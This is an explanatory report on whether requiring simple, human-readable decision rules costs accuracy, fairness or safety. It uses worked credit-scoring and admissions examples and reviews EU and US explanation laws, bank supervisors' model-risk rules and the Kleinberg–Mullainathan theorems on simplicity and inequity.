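# What Requiring Simple, Human-Readable Rules Costs in Fairness and Safety

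## Simple rules, black boxes and the two positions

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use statistical models to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay, a patient will fall ill, or a released defendant will be arrested again. A developer fits the model to records of past cases, and the model then gives each new case a score that someone acts on. Some models are simple enough to fit on an index card, while others combine hundreds of inputs in ways that no person can follow. Researchers call the second kind black boxes, a term that also covers any model a company keeps secret, however small.

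Laws and supervisors increasingly impose legibility mandates, which require that people be able to understand how an automated system reached its decision. One way to comply is to replace the black box with a simple rule, a model small enough for a person to hold in mind and work through by hand. Researchers disagree about whether this makes decisions less accurate, less fair or less safe, partly because they use "interpretable" for models of very different sizes.

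### One loan application, four models

FICO, the company behind the main consumer credit score in the United States, released loan records in 2018 for a public contest in explainable machine learning. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes the data as covering 10,459 homeowners who asked for a credit line of $5,000 to $150,000, with 23 facts about each from a credit bureau. The task is to predict who will fall about 90 days behind on payments within two years. Roughly half did, so this group is riskier than a bank's usual customers.

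An invented applicant scores 72 on the outside risk estimate, a summary measure on which higher is safer. Her accounts are 48 months old on average, 20 of them are in good standing, and a lender last inquired about her credit three months ago.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, fitted a points scorecard to these data. It has five lines:

| Condition | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
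| Outside risk estimate of 79 or less | 3 | 3 |
| Outside risk estimate of 70 or less | 3 | 0 |
| 12 or fewer accounts in good standing | 2 | 0 |
| Months since last inquiry is 0 or a negative code | 2 | 0 |
| That field holds the code for missing data | −4 | 0 |

She scores 3, which means a 32 percent risk of default according to the table printed under the card. A score of 5 means 50 percent. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 50 percent or more, she gets the loan.

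A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) includes a tree with two steps. If the applicant's accounts are more than 59.5 months old on average, she needs a risk estimate above 70.5 to pass. If they are younger, she needs one above 78.5. Our applicant has young accounts and an estimate of 72, so the lender refuses her. The same paper includes a longer tree with seven end points, in which a person with an estimate between 70.5 and 78.5 passes if her last inquiry is more than half a month old. Our applicant meets that condition, so she passes. The short tree classified 70.7 percent of the test cases correctly, and the longer one 71.9 percent. This is a small example of model multiplicity, in which models of nearly equal accuracy, here built by one team from one dataset, give different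 decisions for the same person.

An additive model replaces the questions with curves. It has one curve per input, the curve converts the input into points, and the points add up. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the best-known modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine or EBM, writes the form as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each f is a curve, β₀ is a starting value and g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the points add. The training procedure improves one curve at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so that the order of the inputs does not matter. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a relative of this model for the FICO data. They sorted the 23 inputs into ten themes, computed a separate risk for each theme and then combined the ten. On their curve for the outside risk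 estimate, a 72 adds about 0.27 points of risk and a 33 adds about 1.80. A loan officer can read that curve at a glance, but to get the applicant's final score she would want a computer.

The last model is a boosted-tree ensemble. It adds up the outputs of many small trees, and each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. McTavish and colleagues compared their single trees with an ensemble of 100, each up to three questions deep. Scoring our applicant would mean following 100 paths and summing 100 numbers, and even then nobody could explain her score in a sentence.

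The extra complexity improved accuracy very little on these data. Chen and colleagues report 73.8 percent accuracy for their additive model and 73.2 percent for XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees. That difference is small compared with the variation of about two points from one test split to the next. Cynthia Rudin, the leading advocate of interpretable models, is a co-author of the scorecard, the trees and the additive model, but a rival contest entry had similar results. Its developers report in *AI Explainability 360* (2021) that two rules with three conditions each reached 72 percent accuracy, against about 74 percent for the best model of any kind.

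### Three meanings of "interpretable"

The strictest meaning is that a person can compute the output by hand. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, follow earlier writers in calling such a model simulatable, and they include small decision trees in this class. The scorecard is also simulatable. The judges of FICO's contest measured this property by showing data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions, asking them to predict the output, and scoring their accuracy and speed.

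A looser meaning is that a person can read each part separately, although the whole is too large to work through. Billa and colleagues call such models decomposable and include the EBM among them. The EBM consists of its curves, so anyone who reads them is reading the actual reasons for a score.

In the weakest sense, a model is called interpretable or explainable when it has only a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account of a black box produced after training. The approximation can mislead. Chen and colleagues describe a credit-score user who is praised for low credit use but warned about having too few accounts, and who cannot tell whether to borrow more or less. Such explanations are also hard to check. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) derives reasons for refusal from boosted trees, and tries the method on the FICO records by comparing each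 declined applicant with 30 who passed. Because real records do not include the true reasons, the study could test the accuracy of its evidence only on simulated applicants.

These distinctions matter because writers often apply results about readable parts to rules that a person can work by hand. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts both additive models and carefully optimised trees as simple because they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Few people could keep twenty-three curves in their heads, though the curves may well fit on a sheet of paper. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, find no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they grant that there is "almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", above all for extremely small models. The FICO data are consistent with this.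 In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a single tree grown by the standard 1984 method got 71.2 percent right, 2.6 points below the additive model, or about 260 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. A benchmark that compares additive models with boosted trees would not show this difference.

Using fewer inputs can bring an EBM much closer to a scorecard. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) finds that 10 of 86 inputs give nearly all the predictive power on records from Lending Club, an online lender. An EBM using only those 10 would have ten curves, though it would still not be a scorecard.

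### Measuring accuracy, fairness and safety

Suppose a model sorts 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B into low-risk and high-risk bands, and the lender approves those in the low-risk band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 72 | 36 |
| Approved, defaults | 8 | 4 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 8 | 24 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 12 | 36 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right, here 156 of 200, or 78 percent. AUC measures ranking. It is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and the model in this example gets 0.79. Moving the cut-off between approval and refusal changes accuracy but not AUC.

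The simplest measure of group fairness is the gap in approval rates, which is 40 percentage points here (80 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B). Lawyers call such a gap disparate impact when the rule that produces it does not name the group. Another measure is the rejection rate among people who would have repaid, which is 10 percent in group A (8 of 80) and 40 percent in group B (24 of 60). A third measure, calibration, is whether a score means the same thing in both groups. The model in this example is perfectly calibrated, since 10 percent of the low-risk band and 60 percent of the high-risk band default in both groups, yet it rejects creditworthy members of group B four times as often as those in group A. A claim that simple rules are "less fair" is therefore vague unless its author names the measure.

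Safety in this debate means both making fewer harmful errors, such as granting a loan that ruins a borrower or refusing somebody who would have repaid, and being able to find and correct faults. A readable model has an obvious advantage in the second. The fourth line of the scorecard is an example. According to the documentation that Chen and colleagues cite, the code −7 in that field can mean that there were no inquiries. Taken literally, the card adds two points of risk for a person about whom no lender has inquired, just as it does for someone who applied for credit this month. The developers may have recoded the field first, but anyone with the card and the documentation can raise the question in a minute, while a similar quirk in a model made of 100 trees could go unnoticed for years.

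Finding faults can also improve accuracy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data improved it significantly. But the two parts of safety can conflict if the model with the fewest errors is the one whose remaining errors are hardest to trace.

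### The two positions

On one side, Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at Chicago, prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) that for any simple rule of a certain broad kind, there is a more complex one that both picks better applicants and admits more of them from the disadvantaged group. They measure equity by that group's share of everyone admitted, which in the example above is 40 of 120, or a third. The example also illustrates why a more complex rule can do better. The refused members of group B include 24 people who would have repaid, and a model with one more useful input might have told some of them apart from the other 36. Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, economists at Stanford and Chicago, also see a case for complex models. Their paper *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) models a regulator who cannot fully inspect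 a lender's algorithm. They conclude that allowing only fully transparent rules is wasteful unless the regulator's and lender's aims are far apart or simple rules lose little. They propose permitting the complex model and auditing it with a post-hoc explanation aimed at the specific worry, such as racial disparity. They tried this on credit-bureau data with a boosted-tree lending model that used more than 500 inputs.

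Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, leads the other side with a group of colleagues. She calls it a myth that making a model interpretable necessarily makes it less accurate. When outcomes are noisy, as loan defaults and re-arrests are, many different models are almost as accurate as the best one. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, and Rudin argues that a large one is likely to contain a model people can read. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to fairness in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They argue that with so many good models to choose from, a developer can often pick a fairer one without losing performance. Rudin rejects the audit that Blattner and colleagues favour. She points out that an explanation that matches the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, so nobody can fully trust either the explanation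 or the model. Her claim concerns noisy problems, mostly those with tables of meaningful facts, and she accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, but people who quote her tend to leave out these limits.

The two sides contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a simple rule as one that gives the same score to distinguishable applicants, and they acknowledge that simplification is only one route to interpretability. An additive model that keeps every input need not group applicants this way. Rudin concedes that very small models have drawbacks. The real disagreement is over post-hoc explanation, which Blattner and colleagues would build regulation on and Rudin would keep out of high-stakes decisions.

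How a legibility mandate affects fairness and safety therefore depends on four questions, and no single kind of evidence answers them all. The first is whether the mandate pushes developers to simplify their models, or whether they keep the black box and attach an explanation. The texts of the laws and the conduct of firms are evidence on this. The second is how much accuracy developers lose if they do simplify. Proofs can show that a loss must exist under stated assumptions, but only benchmarks can measure whether it is a tenth of a point or five points. The third is who bears the loss, since a rule can keep its average accuracy while its errors shift onto one group. The fourth is whether legibility makes up for these losses by helping people find faults in the model and make better decisions with it. Answering that takes field cases and experiments, because it depends on how people behave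 when they use a readable model.

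## What explanation laws require and how developers respond

The main explanation laws in Europe and the United States govern what a company must tell a person it has refused, or what a bank must be able to show its supervisor. They leave the choice of model to the company and do not require a simple rule. But they can make a complex model more expensive to run, so whether they lead to simpler models depends on how large that added expense is and whether firms have a cheaper way to comply.

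### The European right to an explanation

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, apply to automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 lets people request the data a company holds on them and, for such decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase created a right to have an individual decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held on 27 February 2025 that it did.

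The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which could not explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed her more information, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied.

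CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to list the scores the same calculation produced in the six months before and after hers.

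The CJEU set a different standard, requiring the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data went into the decision. Sending only a complex formula or a description of every step of the computation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for her to use. In its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used her data. A complicated calculation does not excuse the company from explaining. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

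The GDPR therefore permits a black box with a post-hoc explanation. A company can produce a counterfactual simply by rerunning its model with altered inputs. But the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied". A company that fits a simpler model to imitate the original, then uses the simpler model to explain decisions, may not be meeting that requirement. The court did not rule on such approximations.

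The facts of the case also suggest that a simpler model might not have solved CK's problem. The expert's list of factors, values and intervals matches the parts of a points scorecard, so Dun & Bradstreet's model may already have been fairly simple. CK could not follow it because the company, citing trade secrets, would not show it to her. The court ruled that in such disputes a company must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right of access. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

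A scoring company also cannot easily avoid these rules by leaving the final refusal to its client. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The EU may still change these rules, as a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

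### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that judge people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets a person harmed by a decision ask that organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a refused borrower will often have to rely on the GDPR instead.

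Neither article specifies a type of model. Article 13 concerns the output, and an organisation can often interpret a score correctly without tracing the computation, for example by knowing the score's error rate and the groups for which it is unreliable. The Act therefore lets the developer choose between a simple rule and a black box with an explanation.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending regulation has moved the Act's high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, giving developers more time. The law firm Cooley dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit, hiring and education, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. That is 16 months later than the original date, so nobody can yet observe how firms behave under Article 13.

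### Refusal notices in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give the principal reasons for turning an applicant down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says each reason must accurately describe a factor the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant cannot see how that factor, such as "age of automobile", relates to repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

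The commentary also describes ways of choosing the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 35 points for the age of their accounts and 45 for their use of credit, while a refused applicant has 20 and 40. She falls short by 15 on account age and 5 on credit use, so the letter lists account age first. With a scorecard or an additive model, this takes one subtraction per factor. A boosted-tree ensemble does not assign points to individual factors, so the lender needs a post-hoc method to create them. The rules allow this because the regulation does not prescribe a method and the commentary accepts any that gives substantially similar results.

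The bureau had gone further in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau warned that ticking a reason on its sample form was enough only if the reason was specific and a principal one for the refusal. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register notice (2025), which describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and says the bureau will cut its enforcement back to what statutes require. In an article updated later that month, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)) counts 67 withdrawn documents and explains how lawyers can still use them in court.

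The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a black-box model must still give applicants accurate reasons. A federal agency is now less likely to check those reasons.

### Supervisors' rules for bank models

Bank supervisors, by contrast, want a bank's own staff to understand a model well enough to challenge it. They ask for this through rules on model risk, the danger of losses from a faulty or misused model. *Managing explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, reviews such rules from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. It finds that few of the documents mention explainability by name. They imply it through requirements that directors understand the models, that developers document the logic, and that independent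 reviewers judge whether the method is sound.

Canada's *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will be one of the more explicit explainability requirements when it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all federally regulated banks and insurers. The required level of explainability varies with a model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. An institution using "black box approaches" should consider whether it needs alternative controls. OSFI confirms in its *Backgrounder* that the guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach.

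The guideline does make complex models harder to use. An institution must give each model a risk rating, and complexity is one of the factors that can raise it. A higher rating brings more frequent and intensive reviews, more documentation, closer monitoring and approval at a more senior level. If the risk is still too high, the guideline lists "pursuing a different modeling approach" among the possible responses. A bank choosing between an additive model and a boosted ensemble that is half a point more accurate might reasonably decide that the gain doesn't justify the extra work. This is probably the most realistic way for a mandate to produce simpler models, and it doesn't require a rule against complex ones.

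The United States has moved in the other direction. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the guidance that large banks had followed since 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which issued the new guidance jointly, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The guidance excludes generative AI, simple arithmetic, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would therefore cover a five-line scorecard fitted to data but not a lending rule that a manager wrote from experience.

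Some supervisors are stricter. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a vendor's model unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it. Pressure to keep models simple is strongest for those that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. The results of these models must be "plausible and intuitive", a requirement for which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch supervisors. A complex model can fail this requirement even when its estimates are better. Machine learning is not completely barred even here, since the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used it to calculate capital for credit risk.

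The international association of insurance supervisors explicitly offers insurers the option of simplifying their models. Under its 2025 guidance, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, an insurer could deploy only simple, explainable systems, or keep a complex one in the background to challenge and tune a traditional model. It could consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools are weak. It could also keep the complex model and add explanation tools, human oversight and other safeguards.

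### What lenders and insurers do

There is less evidence on how developers behave than the volume of rules would suggest. The most direct account comes from FinRegLab, an American non-profit that studies financial technology and took funding for this project from Mastercard's philanthropic arm, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures. Its researchers interviewed lenders, technology firms, consumer advocates and regulators. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that some lenders limit a model's complexity from the start, some apply post-hoc methods to a complex model, and others combine the two. So at least some lenders simplify their models in response to concerns about transparency. But the overview does not report how many lenders use each approach, how much complexity the first group gives up, or how much accuracy it loses. Even a constrained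 model can be far from a simple rule, as when a lender limits each of its boosted trees to two questions.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, the methods British financial firms most often used to explain their models were feature importance, which ranks inputs by their influence on the model, and a related method called SHAP. Banks told the European Banking Authority in 2023 that they used several techniques, including counterfactuals. These answers show that many firms explain complex models after building them. The surveys cannot show how many firms kept an old regression because they expected trouble with a supervisor, since those firms had no black box to explain.

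Half of the British respondents also said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. This matters for forecasting the effects of mandates, because a bank that buys its model cannot simplify it and can only ask the vendor for an explanation or look for another vendor.

Industry groups tend to describe explanation requirements as an obstacle. In a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, a trade association, and the accounting firm EY, explainability was the issue that financial firms raised most often with supervisors. The survey measures concern, and firms that want lighter rules have reason to express it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise warn that strict requirements could keep banks from using better models, but they present this as a risk to be weighed and do not count any models that banks abandoned. In Canada, institutions asked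 for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some, according to its letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*. Uncertainty about what a supervisor will accept may deter a cautious bank as much as the rule itself.

### Explanations that comply without informing

Post-hoc explanation is the main alternative to simplifying the model, and it is usually cheaper because the lender keeps the model it has. There are three common methods. A counterfactual reports a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the black box on them and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP compares the applicant with reference cases by switching the inputs from the reference values to hers one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output, and averaging over every possible order.

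Even with a very small model, such an explanation depends heavily on choices the applicant never sees. The two-step tree refused the earlier FICO applicant, whose accounts were 48 months old and whose risk estimate was 72. To pass, she needed an estimate above 78.5, or above 70.5 with accounts older than 59.5 months. The table shows the SHAP calculation for her refusal, using three invented reference applicants who all pass.

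| Reference applicant | Blame on account age | Blame on risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts 70 months old, estimate 75 | 100% | 0% |
| Accounts 50 months old, estimate 80 | 0% | 100% |
| Accounts 70 months old, estimate 80 | 50% | 50% |

All three rows are correct. In the top row, switching only the estimate to 72 leaves the reference applicant approved, while switching only the account age to 48 months leads to a refusal, so the refusal is attributed entirely to age. In the bottom row, neither switch alone leads to a refusal, so it is attributed equally to the two inputs. In practice a lender averages over many reference cases, and the attribution depends on which ones it picks. The American commentary explicitly allows comparison with either people who barely passed or all applicants. A lender could therefore choose which reason to put first without writing anything false.

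Counterfactuals also leave the lender to choose what to report. This applicant would pass if her risk estimate rose by seven points. She would also pass if she waited a year without opening a new account and her estimate stayed the same. The second fact is far more useful to her, but the judges in the Dun & Bradstreet case did not say which changes a company must report. She could find both routes herself if the lender showed her the tree, but with a model of 100 trees she would have to trust the lender to look for them.

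Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list further weaknesses that appear when the model is large. An explanation may misdescribe what the model did, a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and there is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also cite 2020 work showing that a developer can manipulate a black box so that its explanation is plausible but misleading. A 2022 paper they cite argues that post-hoc explanations fail when the two parties have opposed interests, because the party producing the explanation can choose among many. A lender and an applicant it has refused have opposed interests of this kind.

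The best evidence against the claim that post-hoc explanations are always unreliable comes from tests that FinRegLab ran with two Stanford economists. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess 2023) gives the full results. According to FinRegLab's overview, the team built four credit card models, from a regression with more than 40 inputs to a neural network with several hundred, and tried explanation tools from seven vendors alongside free ones. Some tools reliably identified the inputs that mattered for a given regulatory task, even in the complex models, though none did best at every task. The tests don't resolve the applicant's complaint, because a lender can use a tool that identifies the right inputs and still send a letter that gives only "length of residence" as the reason.

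Proposals to regulate through targeted explanations send them to a regulator, who can ask for a second method, a different reference group or a rerun of the model, whereas an applicant gets only one letter. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to require a suite of methods for complex models. They would let a bank keep a model that falls slightly short on explainability if it performs clearly better than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards such as frequent testing and an automatic shut-off. They would also have developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, which current rules seldom require directly.

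### Do mandates cause simplification?

The evidence that explanation laws lead developers to use simpler models is weak. FinRegLab's interviews show that some lenders limit complexity partly out of concern about transparency, but not that the law was decisive, because a lender may also prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to maintain and less likely to fail when the economy changes. All American lenders must give applicants reasons for a refusal, so researchers have no exempt group to compare them with. The European surveys record explanation tools among firms that already use machine learning, but do not track whether a firm's models became simpler after a rule took effect.

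The evidence that explanation laws let firms keep black-box models is much stronger, because it comes from the text of the laws and the tools firms report using. A study that assumes every lender must switch to a simple rule therefore estimates the losses under a stricter law than any of these.

Better evidence may come from comparing Canadian and American banks. American supervisors loosened their model-risk guidance in April 2026, and Canada's stricter guideline takes effect in May 2027. If Canadian banks then move towards smaller models while similar American banks do not, that would be the first good sign that a mandate changes what developers build. The comparison would be imperfect because several large banks operate in both countries and may use the same models in each.

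## A proof that simplifying a rule costs accuracy and equity

Explanation laws rarely force developers to simplify their rules, but some developers do so anyway. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that when a rule is simplified, some more complex rule does better on both accuracy and equity. Their proof covers any process that ranks applicants and accepts those at the top, such as hiring, lending or college admission. The proof is sound, but its implications for a legibility mandate are less clear, because a profit-seeking lender would not build that more complex rule, and in some settings it would be illegal.

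### The model

Each applicant has a set of features, such as grades and essay quality, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f gives the applicant's true value to the decision-maker, such as the chance of repaying a loan or finishing a degree. It depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features have the same value even if they belong to different groups.

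The groups differ in how often their members have the good features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that the ratio of A applicants to D applicants rises with f, which they call the disadvantage condition. If f(x) > f(x′) for two sets of features x and x′, then

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

where μ(x, A) is the share of all applicants who have features x and belong to group A.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features and ignores the rest, as in "high grades, any essay", and everyone in a cell gets the same score, the average f of its members. The decision-maker admits the highest-scoring cell first and works down, drawing lots in the cell where the places run out. Short decision trees have this form, and so do rules that use only a few of the available inputs. At least one cell must combine people with different values of f, since otherwise grouping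 would lose nothing.

Efficiency is the average f of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D. One rule strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number of places.

### Two hundred applicants

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the idea with a college that stops reading admission essays. The figures below are invented. They satisfy the disadvantage condition because the values in the last column fall as f falls.

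| Grades | Essay | f | Group A | Group D | A applicants per D applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| High | Weak | 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Low | Strong | 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Low | Weak | 0.2 | 10 | 45 | 0.2 |

The college has 50 places. If it ranks by grades alone, the 100 applicants with high grades form one cell with an average f of 0.75, and a lottery admits half of them. On average, 15 of the 50 admitted applicants (30 percent) come from group D. The ten D applicants with high grades and strong essays have the same 50 percent chance as applicants with high grades and weak essays.

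Suppose the college admits those ten first and draws the other 40 from the remaining 90 applicants with high grades. These 90 have an average f of 0.733, so the average for the class is (10 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.733) / 50, or 0.77. About nine of the 40 come from group D, which brings the group's share of the class to 38 percent. Both the average f and group D's share have gone up. The college could raise them further by ranking the 30 group A applicants with high grades and weak essays below the other 70 high-grade applicants. Those 70 have an average f of 0.81, and 43 percent of them are from group D.

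| Rule for filling 50 places | Average f | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Grades alone | 0.75 | 30% |
| Ten best D applicants first, then grades | 0.77 | 38% |
| Grades, with A applicants who wrote weak essays moved down | 0.81 | 43% |
| Grades and group | 0.77 | 0% |
| True f | 0.90 | 20% |

The fourth row shows what happens if the college still doesn't read essays but starts to look at group membership. Applicants with high grades have an average f of 0.77 in group A and 0.70 in group D, because fewer of those in group D have strong essays. A college that wants the best class will therefore take all 50 from group A.

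### The two theorems

According to the improvement theorem, for every simple rule there is another rule that is strictly better. Efficiency and equity, alone or in any combination, therefore never give a decision-maker a reason to choose the simple rule.

The incentive theorem concerns rules that ignore group membership and lump together applicants with different values of f. Splitting every cell of such a rule by group always raises efficiency and lowers equity. A college that reads essays gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, because grades and essay together determine f. If it stops reading them, group membership becomes a clue about the missing essay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to stereotyping, in which people treat distinguishable individuals as one category.

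They also show that group membership can predict whether someone is qualified better than any single feature that determines it. Suppose an applicant is qualified if at least two of three features are present, and each feature is present in 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group D. The groups are equally large, half of all applicants will be admitted, and the decision-maker may check only one fact about each person. If she checks one of the three features and admits those who have it, 91 percent of them will be qualified. If she checks group membership and admits group A, 97 percent will be. The most accurate rule limited to a single input would therefore use group membership, even though it has no effect on anyone's qualifications.

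### Why the theorems hold

The incentive theorem has the shorter proof. Inside any cell of a rule that ignores group, both groups have the same possible values of f, but the disadvantage condition makes the higher values relatively more common in group A, so group A has the higher average. Splitting the cell by group ranks its A applicants above the D applicants they used to tie with, and may also move them above other cells. Each move can only raise or preserve the average f of those admitted, and can only lower or preserve group D's share. Repeating the split in every cell proves the theorem.

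Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the improvement theorem by finding a few applicants whose misranking under the simple rule reduces both efficiency and equity. In a cell that ignores group, some D applicants and some A applicants have the best combination of features. Those D applicants have an f above the cell's average, so moving a small slice of them up to the rank that matches their f raises both efficiency and equity, as it did when the college admitted the ten. Moving down a small slice of the cell's weakest A applicants works for the same reason. The slices have to be small because removing too many good applicants could lower the average f of the rest of the cell below that of the next cell.

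Rules that separate the groups, such as ranking by grades and group, are harder to improve on, because moving good D applicants to the top of a cell that contains only D applicants improves efficiency but may not change equity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under the disadvantage condition, such a rule always ranks some A applicants above D applicants with identical features. The decision-maker can then raise the D applicants, lower the A applicants, or put some of each in a new cell between the two. In the example, an A applicant with high grades and a strong essay is in a cell with a score of 0.77, while a D applicant with the same record is in a cell with a score of 0.70. Moving the ten D applicants to the front raises efficiency from 0.77 to 0.80 and group D's share from zero to 20 percent.

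A broader version of the theorem covers some rules that can be strictly improved only with a lottery. The lottery can put two applicants with the same features and group in different cells, which would be awkward to explain to the applicant who loses.

### The ban-the-box comparison

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, as an example of the incentive theorem. The laws are meant to help people with convictions, but they also remove a fact correlated with race.

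Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on applications. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctly black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. At companies that had asked about records, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the law and 43 percent more after it. Employers who could no longer see an applicant's record apparently used race to guess at it.

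The experiment supports the general worry about removing information, but the mechanism may differ from the one in the theorem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's decision-maker knows the exact averages and discriminates because doing so improves the result. Agan and Starr think employers relied on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates. If so, some of the discrimination gained the employers nothing. The employers could also still infer race from applicants' names, whereas shortening a lender's scorecard does not give its software access to race, although other inputs may act as proxies for it.

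Evidence on employment itself is less settled. According to EconoFact, an economics website, researchers estimated that ban-the-box laws reduced employment among young black men without a college degree by 5.1 percent. Bans on checking applicants' credit histories appear to have had a similar effect, lowering job-finding rates for black job-seekers by 7 to 16 percent. But *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) found and corrected errors in the list of laws behind the ban-the-box estimate. After the corrections, the estimate barely changed in one national survey, but another survey with a much larger sample no longer showed a detectable effect.

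### The most accurate rule can be less equitable

If the college reads every essay and ranks by true f, it admits the 50 applicants with high grades and strong essays. The average rises to 0.90, but group D's share of the class falls from 30 percent under grades alone to 20 percent. This happens because group D makes up a larger share of the high-grade applicants with weak essays than of those with strong essays.

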